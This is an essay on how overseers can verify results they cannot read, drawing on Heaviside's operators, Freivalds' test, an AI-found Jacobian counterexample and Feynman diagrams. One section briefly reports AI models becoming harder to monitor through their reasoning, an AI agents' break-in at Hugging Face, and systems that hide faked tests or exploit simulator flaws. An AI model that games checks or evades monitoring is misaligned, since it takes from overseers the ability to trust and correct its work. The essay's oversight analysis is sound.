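# How overseers can check results produced in representations they do not share

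## The problem of judging work one cannot read

An overseer decides whether to accept a piece of work, usually by reading it. A referee goes through a proof line by line, and an engineer goes through a colleague's calculations. Sometimes reading fails because the work comes in symbols, ideas or quantities that the reader cannot handle. Mathematicians and physicists have faced this problem for centuries, whenever a colleague wrote in a new notation or reasoned from new principles. People who supervise artificial intelligence now face it in the proofs and code that AI systems write, and in the working that some models produce before they answer.

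An *overseer* is the person, group or trusted tool that must decide whether to accept a result. The definition includes tools because a program can do part of the checking, though someone must then decide whether to trust the program. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar on human oversight, includes among oversight staff people who can take over control from a system, experts who evaluate individual outputs, and specialists in technical faults. According to the paper, how well oversight works depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An overseer who cannot read the work may fail to identify an error that is plainly visible on the page.

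A *representation* is the notation, concepts, framework or internal states in which someone or something produces a result and expresses the reasons for it. Learning what the marks stand for is only part of learning a representation. The historian David Dunning makes this point about numerals in Quanta Magazine's *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought*. Roman and Hindu-Arabic numerals can name the same numbers, but the Hindu-Arabic system comes with the written procedures for carrying and multiplying that schoolchildren now learn. A clerk who knew what each numeral meant but had not learned these procedures could not have followed a merchant's multiplication.

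AI researchers call the overseer's problem *scalable oversight*, and they have defined it in two ways. The older definition, from 2016, is the problem of training AI systems well with only limited human supervision. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, as the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Hiring more reviewers relieves the first difficulty but may not help with the second. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with a case that involves both, in which no single expert can verify a whole result.

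Bowman's group also tried to study the problem before systems broadly surpassed people. Their design, taken from an earlier proposal called sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. The ordinary people must get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the outcome only at the end. A small first trial used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. People who could question an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The result is encouraging, but it rests on 100 questions per task and four participants for each. The participants also lacked only knowledge or time, and they could read everything the assistant wrote because it was in English.

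### Four things to check

Suppose an AI system gives a hospital a new program for allocating operating theatres, along with a 300-page argument that the program "never double-books a room". The hospital's overseer must settle four separate questions.

- **What the claim means.** Two operations may not overlap while the cleaning after one runs into the start of the next. Whether that counts as double-booking depends on a definition somewhere in the 300 pages.
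- **Whether it is true.** Once the meaning is fixed, the program either does or does not keep to it on every possible set of bookings.
- **Whether the stated reasons support it.** The argument may contain a mistake on page 212 even if the program works perfectly.
- **How the system produced it.** The system may have solved the general problem, or it may have adjusted the program until it passed the sample bookings that the hospital supplied.

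Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. A flawless argument can establish a claim that guarantees less than the hospital thought, and a claim can be true even when the argument for it is bad. The program's history matters much more when the overseer cannot check the claim directly, because she is then relying on the way the system works, and will probably rely on it again.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) take the view that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is meaningless. They have in mind the code and experiments used to build new AI systems, where unread work can hide incomplete implementations or faked tests. Their view is reasonable for that kind of work but too strong as a general rule, because an overseer can sometimes establish that a claim is true without any understanding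 of how it was found.

Anyone can confirm that 8051 is not a prime number by multiplying 83 by 97. These two factors are a *certificate*, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer with little work and without repeating or understanding the method that found it. The check works whether the factors came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess.

The multiplication test also has *soundness*. A method or checker is sound if it never accepts a false result. No two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to a prime, so no false certificate can pass the test. Running the theatre program on a thousand sample bookings is not sound, because a program that fails only on some other booking would pass. A sound checker may still reject true claims or give no verdict on them.

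Most claims have no certificate as short as two factors, but many mathematical claims, and some claims about software, have a *formal proof*, which is written in a fixed logical language with every step included so that a program can check it. Proofs in mathematics journals, by contrast, skip steps that the author expects a trained reader to supply. People or AI systems can write formal statements and proofs in a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, which is software that checks them.

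Proof assistants are large programs and so contain mistakes, which is why their designers commonly leave the final check to a *kernel*, the small part of the software that determines whether a proof is valid. Other parts may search for steps or fill in omissions by any method, because the kernel checks the finished proof afterwards. A fault in these parts can waste time, but it should not let an invalid proof through. If the kernel is correct, the overseer knows that an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. She still has to find out whether that statement means what she wanted, which in the hospital's case means going back to the cleaning times.

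### Four kinds of gap

Overseers fail to read work for different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

**Unfamiliar symbols for known ideas.** Suppose a surveyor writes × + 2 3 4 where her client would write (2 + 3) × 4. Once the client learns that each operation stands before its two inputs, he can rewrite every line in his own notation and check it there. This is a simple case of *translation*, which means restating a result and its reasons in terms the overseer already uses, so that he can judge each step. People may be slow to agree on a common notation even when translation is easy. English mathematicians kept Newton's notation for the calculus long after the rest of Europe had developed the subject using Leibniz's. According to Dunning in Quanta Magazine, students in the early nineteenth century resented this but had to wait for change until their own generation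 set the examination questions.

Suppose a program that predicts power cuts prints a warning whenever a quantity *q*, which it computes from forty meter readings, rises above 0.7. An engineer can learn the formula for *q* in a few minutes and still not know what *q* measures, because it corresponds to nothing in her trade. The undated essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this gap will probably widen as AI systems surpass people, and compares the overseer to people in the year 500 listening to a modern physicist explain his electronics. It predicts much less trouble with everyday categories such as dogs and tables, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than the features people already use. The essay argues from general considerations and reports no measurements. It also warns that if the overseer depends on the system to explain its own concepts, the explanation can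 mislead her too, which is true whether or not the predictions are right.

Suppose Ana proves that an endless list of numbers contains a zero by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it doesn't. Ben accepts a proof that something exists only if the proof also gives a way to find it. He understands every line of Ana's proof but rejects its conclusion. Translating the proof would not help him, because he and Ana disagree about which steps a proof may use.

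An unfamiliar notation can also reflect its author's view of a subject's foundations. In 1847 George Boole published a logic written as equations so that readers could use the algebra they knew. Gottlob Frege wanted to show that mathematics was part of logic, so his notation of 1879 could not borrow from mathematics and looked like nothing his readers had seen. A reader who learned the notation would still have had to decide whether mathematics was part of logic.

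A result can have too many steps for a person to check, even when each step is easy to understand. Suppose a railway's computer shows that a timetable is free of collisions by making 40 million comparisons between pairs of train times. A child could check any one of them, but checking them all at one per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take more than five years. Checking a random sample is a good way to find frequent errors but not rare ones. If only one comparison is wrong, a sample of 10,000 has a 1 in 4,000 chance of including it.

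Several of these gaps often occur together. A long machine-written proof may introduce dozens of new definitions, so even a reader with enough time to read it would lack the concepts needed to follow it.

### How a notation becomes readable

Gaps of symbols and concepts can close as people learn to use a new notation. *How Notations Evolve* (Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compares the histories of notations in music, dance, chemistry, physics, programming and several other fields, and identifies 33 recurring patterns. It finds that people invent notations mainly to make complexity manageable. Other common purposes are to store information, compare things, communicate efficiently, keep track of terms during mental calculation, save writing, and let people repeat actions in other places and times. John Venn offered his diagrams as a way to keep track of logical expressions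 with too many terms to manage, and Richard Feynman drew his to shorten calculations in quantum physics. The list does not include making work easy for an outsider to check, and a notation can serve its users very well while giving an outsider no basis for judging their work.

The study divides a notation's social history into three overlapping stages. During *invention and incubation*, one person or a small circle adapts something familiar and revises it while using it. Many of the rules stay in the inventor's head. Feynman meant his diagrams for his own calculations and did not write down even the rule that exactly three lines meet at each junction. His colleague Freeman Dyson refined the theory and published it first. An overseer who meets a notation at this stage may not be able to tell a mistake from an unexplained convention.

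*Dispersion and divergence* follow when other groups adopt the notation and change it to suit their own problems. Labanotation is a system for recording movement, and dancers from different schools can read the same score in different ways. Two competent readers may then disagree about a result because they interpret it differently.

In the stage of *institutionalization and sanctification*, committees, textbooks, examinations and software settle which reading is correct, and changes become slow and expensive. When Deaf users of SignWriting, a script for sign languages, asked to write signs from the signer's viewpoint instead of the observer's, the change took more than four years.

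Fully accepting a notation can also lead people to undervalue what it leaves out. Zhang and colleagues observe that people first use a notation to describe things, then to generate new ideas, and in some cases to judge what counts. They cite a complaint that musicologists who equate music with written scores undervalue the timbres and rhythmic subtleties that scores cannot record. An overseer trained in an established notation may similarly dismiss a new one because it expresses distinctions that hers leaves out.

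New notations also gain acceptance for reasons that have little to do with correctness. The study follows an earlier historian in attributing the equals sign's victory over a rival symbol of Descartes's to Leibniz's prestige. It also notes that formal notation gives an impression of rationality even to people who cannot read it. A better way to justify a new notation is to translate it into an established one. For instance, the designers of a programming language can show that it can express anything computable by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That shows how powerful the language is, but not whether any particular program written in it is correct.

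These histories cover only notations with a well-established character and purpose, so they cannot show how often a good notation disappeared. They may also apply less well to AI systems, because most of the notations were used for years by people who could question the inventor. An AI system may introduce a term and deliver a finished result in it on the same day.

### Why the question is practical now

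The speed of AI output is already a problem for overseers, even when the work uses no new concepts. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before its content exceeds what experts can understand. Some of their evidence is anecdotal, such as an OpenAI researcher's remark that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comment counts are an imperfect measure because a reviewer can read carefully without commenting, but the finding fits what the staff describe. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

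One response is to have AI read the work. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, cites a researcher who studied a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. The researcher concluded that people could not realistically monitor so much activity without more AI. The overseer must then judge the AI monitor's work, which may also be too long to read.

What overseers can read is also changing. Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, text they produce while working towards an answer, and overseers have been able to read it as ordinary language. Mills reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which the company says it did not intend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and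 how far they can control what they write. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, did more without written reasoning the more accurately they predicted. Some kinds of later training could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Some experimental models replace the text entirely with *latent reasoning*, which they carry out in internal numerical states that, according to *Ulterior Motives* (2026), have no inherent textual interpretation.

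## Testing the answer without following the method

An overseer who cannot follow how someone reached an answer may still be able to test the answer against the original problem. Schoolchildren do this when they solve an equation for *x* and then substitute the number back into the equation. In the 1890s the physicist Oliver Heaviside defended a method of calculation by arguing that it gave right answers, although he had no general proof that it was valid.

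### Heaviside's operators

Heaviside (1850–1925) was a self-taught Englishman and former telegraph operator who wanted to know how the current in a circuit or cable changes after someone connects a battery. The answer comes from a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its own rate of change. For a circuit with a resistance and a coil, in suitable units, the equation is

y′ + ay = 1, with y = 0 at t = 0.

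Here y is the current, y′ is its rate of change with time t, and a is a fixed number that depends on the circuit. Heaviside wrote p for the operation of taking a rate of change, then did algebra with p as if it were a number. Dividing by p meant doing the reverse, integrating, which adds up a quantity from time zero. The steps below follow a worked circuit problem in Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* (2007).

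1. Write y′ as py, so that the equation becomes (p + a)y = 1.
2. Divide both sides by p + a, which gives y = 1/(p + a).
3. Expand the fraction in powers of 1/p, as one would with ordinary numbers: 1/p − a/p² + a²/p³ − …
4. Replace each power of 1/p by repeated integration of the constant 1. One integration gives t, two give t²/2!, and n give tⁿ/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. So y = t − at²/2! + a²t³/3! − …
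5. Recognise this sum as the standard series for (1 − e^(−at))/a, where e is about 2.718.

A reader can check the result without accepting step 2, which makes no obvious sense because it divides 1 by an instruction to take a rate of change. The rate of change of (1 − e^(−at))/a is e^(−at). Adding a times the formula, which is 1 − e^(−at), gives exactly 1 at every moment, and at t = 0 the formula gives 0. A numerical check at the single moment t = 1, with a = 2, gives y = 0.43233 and y′ = 0.13534, and 0.13534 + 2 × 0.43233 = 1.

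Substitution shows that the formula is a solution but not that it is the only one. For this equation it is the only one, because the difference between any two solutions would start at zero and change at a rate proportional to its own size, so it would stay at zero.

Heaviside's algebra can also mislead, because p (taking the rate of change) and 1/p (integrating) do not always behave like numbers. Multiplying and dividing by the same number gives the same result in either order, but the order can matter with p and 1/p. Integrating the constant 1 first gives t, whose rate of change is 1. Taking the rate of change first gives 0, and integrating 0 gives 0. The order makes no difference only for quantities that start at zero. In a circuit, as Godoy Simões (2024) explains in *Oliver Heaviside's Operational Calculus*, this means that the coils and capacitors hold no energy at the start. Heaviside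 mostly studied circuits at the moment of switching on, so this condition usually held.

If the current starts at 3 instead of 0, with a = 2, the five steps still lead to (1 − e^(−2t))/2, but the correct answer is 1/2 + (5/2)e^(−2t). Both formulas satisfy y′ + 2y = 1, so an overseer who only substituted them into the equation would accept the wrong one. She must also check the starting value. Dead Reckonings contains an accidental example. Its solution of y″ − y = 1, where y″ is the rate of change of y′ and both y and y′ start at zero, is ½(e^t − e^(−t)) − 1. That formula satisfies the equation but equals −1 at t = 0, because the minus sign between the two exponentials should be a plus.

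### What the Royal Society refused

Heaviside became a fellow of the Royal Society in 1891. The historian Bruce Hunt writes in Physics Today (2012) that the society then published virtually anything a fellow submitted to its *Proceedings*. The society received Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* in December 1892, and published it and a second part. But pure mathematicians disliked how he handled divergent series, which are sums that do not settle on any value as one adds more terms. When he sent in a third part, the society broke with custom and consulted a referee.

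Heaviside often derived two series for the same current. One converged slowly. The other diverged, but it came very close to the right value if he stopped at the smallest term. Dead Reckonings gives such a pair for the current entering one kind of transmission line. When the correct value is 0.3085, the first five terms of the divergent series give 0.3092, and the first sixteen give more than 10. Heaviside found the stopping point by inspecting the terms, and he backed up his work with long numerical calculations.

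The referee was the mathematician William Burnside. According to the Royal Society's catalogue, the nine-page *Referee's report by William Burnside* (1894) criticised the mathematical method and advised against publication. Burnside also wanted Heaviside to remove a reference to "Quaternian professors", who supported a rival notation for quantities with direction, in case it caused offence. In September 1894 Heaviside heard that the paper had been archived and that the committee had not read it, through an oversight. In the *Letter from Oliver Heaviside* (1894) he rejected the idea that the paper was not worth printing, but preferred to withdraw it and publish elsewhere if the decision stood. He published a modified version in the second volume of his *Electromagnetic Theory*.

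Heaviside publicly defended his methods by saying that, properly handled, they gave demonstrably right answers. He asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. This is a good defence of an answer he had checked by substitution, but a weaker one of a paper on a general method, because a reader who has confirmed ten answers still has no rule for telling whether the eleventh will be right. Some of Heaviside's results were wrong because he had not worked out when his steps were valid. Later mathematicians supplied general justifications for much of the method.

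*Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), a lecture to the London Mathematical Society, argues that mathematicians in Britain and France knew the operational calculus well before Heaviside was born, and that his use of symbolic methods had nothing to do with the refusal. This is compatible with Hunt's account, in which the mathematicians objected to the divergent series. If both are right, the referee could read Heaviside's symbols but rejected the reasoning he expressed in them.

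### Checking a product faster than computing it

Substitution is useful to an overseer only if it takes less work than solving the problem again. For some problems, such as multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), mathematicians can state exactly how much less. To find the entry in row 3, column 5 of the product AB, one multiplies each number in row 3 of A by the matching number in column 5 of B and adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, doing this for every entry takes n³ multiplications.

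A supplier delivers a table C and claims that it equals AB. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that never computes AB:

1. Draw a random list r of n numbers, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the resulting list.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final lists differ. Otherwise accept it, or repeat with a new r.

Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers. When n is 1,000, that is 3 million, compared with a billion for multiplying the two matrices by the schoolbook method. Twenty trials take 60 million. Mathematicians know faster ways to multiply matrices, but none that gets down to n² steps.

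A correct C always passes, while a wrong C passes a single trial with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some column j. If the other numbers in r are held fixed, changing the jth number from 0 to 1 changes one entry of the final difference by d. That entry cannot be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

A small example illustrates the bound. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier's C has 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed. With r = (0, 1), one gives (22, 50) and the other (22, 51). Two of the four possible lists expose the error.

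Because the trials are independent, a wrong table passes all twenty with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. The test can still accept a wrong table, but the overseer can make this as unlikely as she wishes by running more trials. The bound holds for every wrong table, including one the supplier designed to deceive her, as long as he cannot predict r. If he knew she would always use (1, 0), he could put anything in the second column without being caught.

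Repeating a random test is much less reassuring without a bound of this kind. An old test for primes, based on a theorem of Fermat's, picks a random number b smaller than n and computes the remainder when bⁿ⁻¹ is divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. The number 56,052,361 is not prime (it equals 211 × 421 × 631), yet more than 99% of the choices of b leave a remainder of 1. It therefore has about an 84% chance of passing twenty trials in a row.

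### A counterexample found with AI

In July 2026 mathematicians had to judge an answer that came with no account of how it was found. It concerned the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem since 1939 about polynomial maps. These maps turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a polynomial built from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Wherever the determinant is not zero, points that are close enough together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Two different points could then never have the same output, however far apart they were.

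Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture was false in a casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) its title. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

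The mathematician Terence Tao set out the check on his blog, in What's new's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It has two parts, and the first needs only fractions. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both u and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the outputs are

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

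So two different points have the same output. A third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), shares it as well.

The second part is to confirm that the determinant equals −2 everywhere. Where y = 0, it is −18x⁴z² + 18x²z − 2 − 18x²z + 18x⁴z², and everything cancels except the −2, but this checks only one slice of the space. Computer algebra software can quickly expand the whole determinant, and an overseer without such software could evaluate it at random points, much as in Freivalds' test. Tao notes that the determinant's degree, its highest total power of x, y and z, is at most 18. Suppose the overseer draws each of a point's three coordinates at random from a million whole numbers. If the determinant were not constant, the chance that it equalled −2 at that point would be at most 18 in a million.

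Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof assistant Isabelle. None of these checks depended on knowing where the map came from. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. Tao explains that it looked miraculous because a determinant of degree 18 in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must vanish, whereas a general degree-seven map with three outputs has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each output. Tao's post of 21 July included a geometric explanation, and Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates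 one by Speyer to 23 July, but by then the conjecture's falsity was not in doubt.

The check disproves only the claim that the map contradicts. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that adding further coordinates and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is still open for two variables.

### Claims with no known short certificate

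One map could refute the Jacobian conjecture because the conjecture was about all maps of a certain kind, but no single map could have proved it had it been true. An example often serves as a certificate for a claim that something exists, but there is usually no such object for a claim that something never happens or that nothing better exists.

Some claims that a problem has no solution have short proofs, even when there are many possibilities to rule out. If five trainees apply for five posts, there are 120 ways to pair them up. A manager can rule out all 120 by pointing out that three of the trainees together qualify for only two of the posts. Philip Hall proved that whenever it is impossible to give every trainee a suitable post, some group of trainees qualifies for fewer posts than it has members.

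Suppose a school wants to fit its exams into three sessions so that no pupil has two at once. Anyone can quickly check a proposed timetable against the class lists. A claim that no timetable exists is harder to check. There may be an obvious reason, such as a pupil with four exams, but mathematicians know of no kind of short certificate that covers every impossible case. Most expect that none exists, though nobody has proved it.

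An overseer without a certificate or a proof can still run tests, but for universal claims about numbers, even an enormous number of successes can mislead her. Only a proof, formal or informal, can establish such a claim. For example, the claim that 991n² + 1 is never a perfect square when n is a positive whole number first fails at the 29-digit value n = 12,055,735,790,331,359,447,442,538,767. A computer that had tested a billion values every second since the Big Bang would not have reached it. Yet anyone who is given that value can confirm the exception with a few long multiplications.

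Tests can at least put a likely upper limit on how often a computer program fails. Suppose each of the thousand sample bookings for the hospital's theatre program was a typical day, chosen at random. A program that double-booked a room on 0.3% of days would still have about a 5% chance of passing all thousand. At 250 operating days a year, that failure rate would mean about three double-bookings every four years. The calculation also assumes that future days will resemble the samples, which may not be true in an epidemic or after the hospital opens a new wing.

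Safety claims about plans are even harder to test. A water company might ask an AI system how to run its reservoirs through a drought, then try the proposed plan in a simulator under a thousand weather patterns. The simulator includes only the pipe failures and public reactions that its designers thought of. The company has no complete description of what could go wrong, whereas Heaviside could check his formula against an equation that fully stated his problem. The company also cannot test the plan on the real reservoirs, because a failure could leave a city without water.

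A good score is even weaker evidence if the system searched through thousands of plans for one that passed, because the search can find a plan that exploits a mistake in the simulator as easily as one that would work. The company can reduce this risk by keeping some weather patterns secret until the plan is final, just as Freivalds' test depends on a list that the supplier cannot predict. Keeping them secret does not help if the simulator leaves out a danger altogether.

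## Having the argument rewritten in familiar terms

When an overseer cannot test an answer well enough, she has to judge the reasoning behind it. If she cannot read the reasoning either, she can ask someone to translate it. A careful translation takes up to four steps:

1. Fix a dictionary that matches each sign or construction in the new representation with something the overseer already uses.
2. Prove that the two versions agree, or compare them on particular cases.
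3. Check the whole argument again in the familiar version.
4. Teach the new representation to the people who will go on using it.

Comparing particular cases can miss a misreading if the cases are poorly chosen. The surveyor writes × + 2 3 4 for (2 + 3) × 4. Suppose her client wrongly believes that each operation takes its two inputs in reverse order. Testing his reading on sums and products cannot reveal the mistake, because order doesn't change their results. He needs a case like − 5 3, which the surveyor means as 2 and he reads as −2.

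Physicists took all four steps with Richard Feynman's diagrams because they wanted to calculate with them. Mathematicians who had to judge a proof by Louis de Branges could take a shorter route because they mainly wanted to know whether his theorem was true.

### Feynman's drawings

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of how electrons and light interact. In it, electrons repel each other by exchanging virtual photons, short-lived particles of light that carry the force. By the 1940s physicists could get good rough answers from the theory, but when they tried to improve on them the equations gave infinity. The algebra was also very long. A student of Werner Heisenberg's who attempted the next approximation in the mid-1930s had to keep track of hundreds of terms (David Kaiser, *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, 2005).

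Feynman kept track of the terms by drawing each way the particles could interact and reading a formula off each drawing. Here two electrons start at points 1 and 2, exchange one photon, and end at points 3 and 4. Time runs up the page.

```
   3             4
    \           /
     \         /
      5 ~~~~~ 6
     /         \
    /           \
   1             2
```

Each part of the drawing stands for a factor in the formula. Most of the factors are amplitudes, complex numbers whose squared size gives a probability.

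| Part of the drawing | Factor in the formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1 to 5 | K(5,1), the amplitude for an electron to travel from 1 to 5 |
| Wavy line between 5 and 6 | δ(5,6), the amplitude for a photon to travel between them |
| Junction at 5 or at 6 | eγ, where e is the electron's charge and γ stands for matrices that keep track of its spin |

Multiplying the factors gives, apart from a constant,

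e² ∬ K(3,5) γ K(5,1) × K(4,6) γ K(6,2) × δ(5,6),

where the integral signs mean adding up over every place and time at which points 5 and 6 could lie. A reader could not guess all the rules from the drawing. Electrons are indistinguishable, for example, so a physicist must also draw the version in which the two electrons end in each other's places, and subtract its formula.

Two electrons can exchange two photons in nine ways, each with four junctions and so a factor of e⁴. Since e² is about 1/137 in suitable units, each extra photon makes the contribution over a hundred times smaller, so physicists can stop after a few terms. Most of the two-photon formulas still gave infinity. Feynman later dealt with these infinities by altering the integrals one at a time.

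Feynman presented the method in the spring of 1948, at a private meeting of 28 theorists at the Pocono Manor Inn in Pennsylvania. The talk went badly. He spoke late in the day, after a very long lecture by Julian Schwinger, who had found a way to remove the infinities without drawings. Hans Bethe had advised Feynman to be mathematical, so he started from a general formula he could not yet fully derive.

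Paul Dirac kept asking whether Feynman's theory was unitary, meaning that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Feynman replied that he did not know, since his electrons could travel backwards in time. Edward Teller asked whether helium could then briefly have three electrons in its lowest state, which the exclusion principle forbids, and Feynman said yes. Niels Bohr objected that quantum mechanics does not allow particles to have definite paths. Others wanted to know the rules for drawing the diagrams.

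Feynman offered to work through an example to show that he got the right answer, much as Heaviside had defended his operators, but the audience did not want to spend the time. An example would not have answered Dirac, because he was asking about every calculation the method allowed. Feynman had more success with Schwinger in the hallway. Neither understood the other's method, but they compared their results term by term and found that the terms corresponded.

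Even Feynman's friends who were experts in the subject, including Bethe, had to ask him repeatedly for coaching. According to Kaiser, Robert Marshak, who had been at the meeting, asked Feynman to do calculations for him. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers were still exchanging letters to find out why they each got a different answer to the same problem.

### Dyson's derivation

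Freeman Dyson, a young mathematician who had come from Cambridge to study physics at Cornell, supplied what the Pocono audience had asked for. At first he too found the diagrams "completely baffling", according to *Dyson on Feynman and Schwinger*. He talked with Feynman often that spring and drove across the country with him in the summer. He then attended Schwinger's lectures in Michigan and talked with him at length. By September he was the only person who had learned both methods from their inventors. Dyson recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he first wrote the work down in Chicago and then wrote the official version in Princeton.

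The *Physical Review* received that version on 6 October 1948. Dyson, in *The Radiation Theories of Tomonaga, Schwinger, and Feynman*, proved that Feynman's and Schwinger's theories were equivalent. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had independently developed an approach much like Schwinger's in Japan. The derivation starts from Tomonaga and Schwinger's equation, in which a quantity H represents the interaction at a single point of space and time. In outline it goes like this:

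1. Solve the equation by successive approximations. The nth correction is an integral of n copies of H multiplied together, with the interactions in a fixed order in time.
2. Let the times vary freely, but always write the later interaction to the left of the earlier one. This counts every case n! times, once for each order of the n interactions, so divide by n!.
3. Split each H into its parts, two for electrons and one for a photon. Pair off parts from different points in every possible way. Each pair contributes a known function, and parts without a partner represent particles that enter or leave.
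4. Draw a point for each H and a line for each pair. The drawing is a Feynman diagram, and the functions are the K and δ of the table.

A physicist who accepted Schwinger's theory could check these steps without any intuition for the drawings. Dirac's question also became easier to discuss, because he could ask it about the starting equation, which used concepts he knew. The derivation also explains much of why the drawings save work. Older methods needed separate terms for a photon that leaves point 5 first and one that leaves point 6 first, while a single drawing covers both.

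Dyson's second paper, *The S Matrix in Quantum Electrodynamics* (1949), gave detailed rules for calculating to any desired accuracy in powers of e². It also showed how to remove the infinities from each calculation by redefining the electron's mass and charge. It did not cover bound states such as atoms, or prove that the sum of the corrections settles on a definite value as more are added. Dyson had shown that Feynman's method was as good as Schwinger's, so any flaw in Schwinger's theory would also affect the diagrams.

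### A comparison of results

In January 1949, before Dyson's first paper was in print, Feynman got a chance to compare his rules with a conventional calculation. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York, Murray Slotnick reported how a neutron interacts with an electron in two versions of meson theory, which physicists then used to describe nuclear forces. He got a finite answer from one version and an infinite answer from the other. Robert Oppenheimer told him from the audience that this must be wrong, because Kenneth Case had just proved the two versions equivalent. Slotnick had no reply, since Case had not yet published his theorem.

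Feynman had never worked on meson theories. That evening he got someone to explain them, turned them into rules for his diagrams and did the calculation. The next morning he looked for Slotnick, partly to check whether he had converted the theories correctly. Slotnick asked what the *q* in Feynman's formula was. It was the momentum the electron transfers in the collision, which Slotnick had taken to be zero throughout. Feynman set *q* to zero and the answers agreed. Slotnick had spent almost two years on the problem, although he had calculated results for the neutron and proton separately, and Feynman only the difference between them.

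When Case gave his talk, Feynman told him his theorem must be wrong. Feynman then had a graduate student teach him the standard formalism so he could read Case's proof, and he found the mistake. Case thanked him for it in the published paper.

The comparison was not blind, because Feynman had heard Slotnick's numbers the evening before. But the two men had used very different methods, which matters more than how many people agree. Two other calculations of the same interaction, both in Schwinger's formalism, agreed with each other but contradicted Slotnick, and in 1952 Leslie Foldy found that Slotnick was right. The match between Feynman's and Slotnick's results also concerned only what the meson theories implied, not whether the theories were correct. Later in 1949 Feynman wrote that his calculations with such theories did not agree well with experiment and that all of the theories were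 probably incorrect.

### Learning the diagrams in person

Dyson's 1949 papers gave step-by-step instructions for using Feynman diagrams, but few physicists learned the diagrams that way. Kaiser found 114 authors who used them in the *Physical Review* between 1949 and 1954. The great majority had learned from Dyson or from someone he had trained, and all but two of the rest had been in direct contact with Feynman. Dyson taught the other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. More than 80 percent of the authors were still graduate students or postdoctoral researchers when they started using the diagrams.

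These figures count only people who published work with the diagrams, so they do not show how many others learned enough from print to follow a colleague's calculation. But departments without a visitor from Princeton did nothing with the diagrams. Fritz Rohrlich, one of the first people Dyson taught, advised a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change his dissertation topic or leave graduate school, because nobody in town could teach him. The Cold War cut Soviet physicists off from such visits, and they took up the diagrams at a comparable pace only after meetings with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

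Good teaching did not prevent mistakes. Two of Dyson's Princeton colleagues, Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll, calculated the strength of the electron's magnetism as 1.001147 in suitable units, which agreed very well with the latest measurements. Eight years later, other physicists found algebraic errors in the calculation, and correcting them changed the fifth decimal place.

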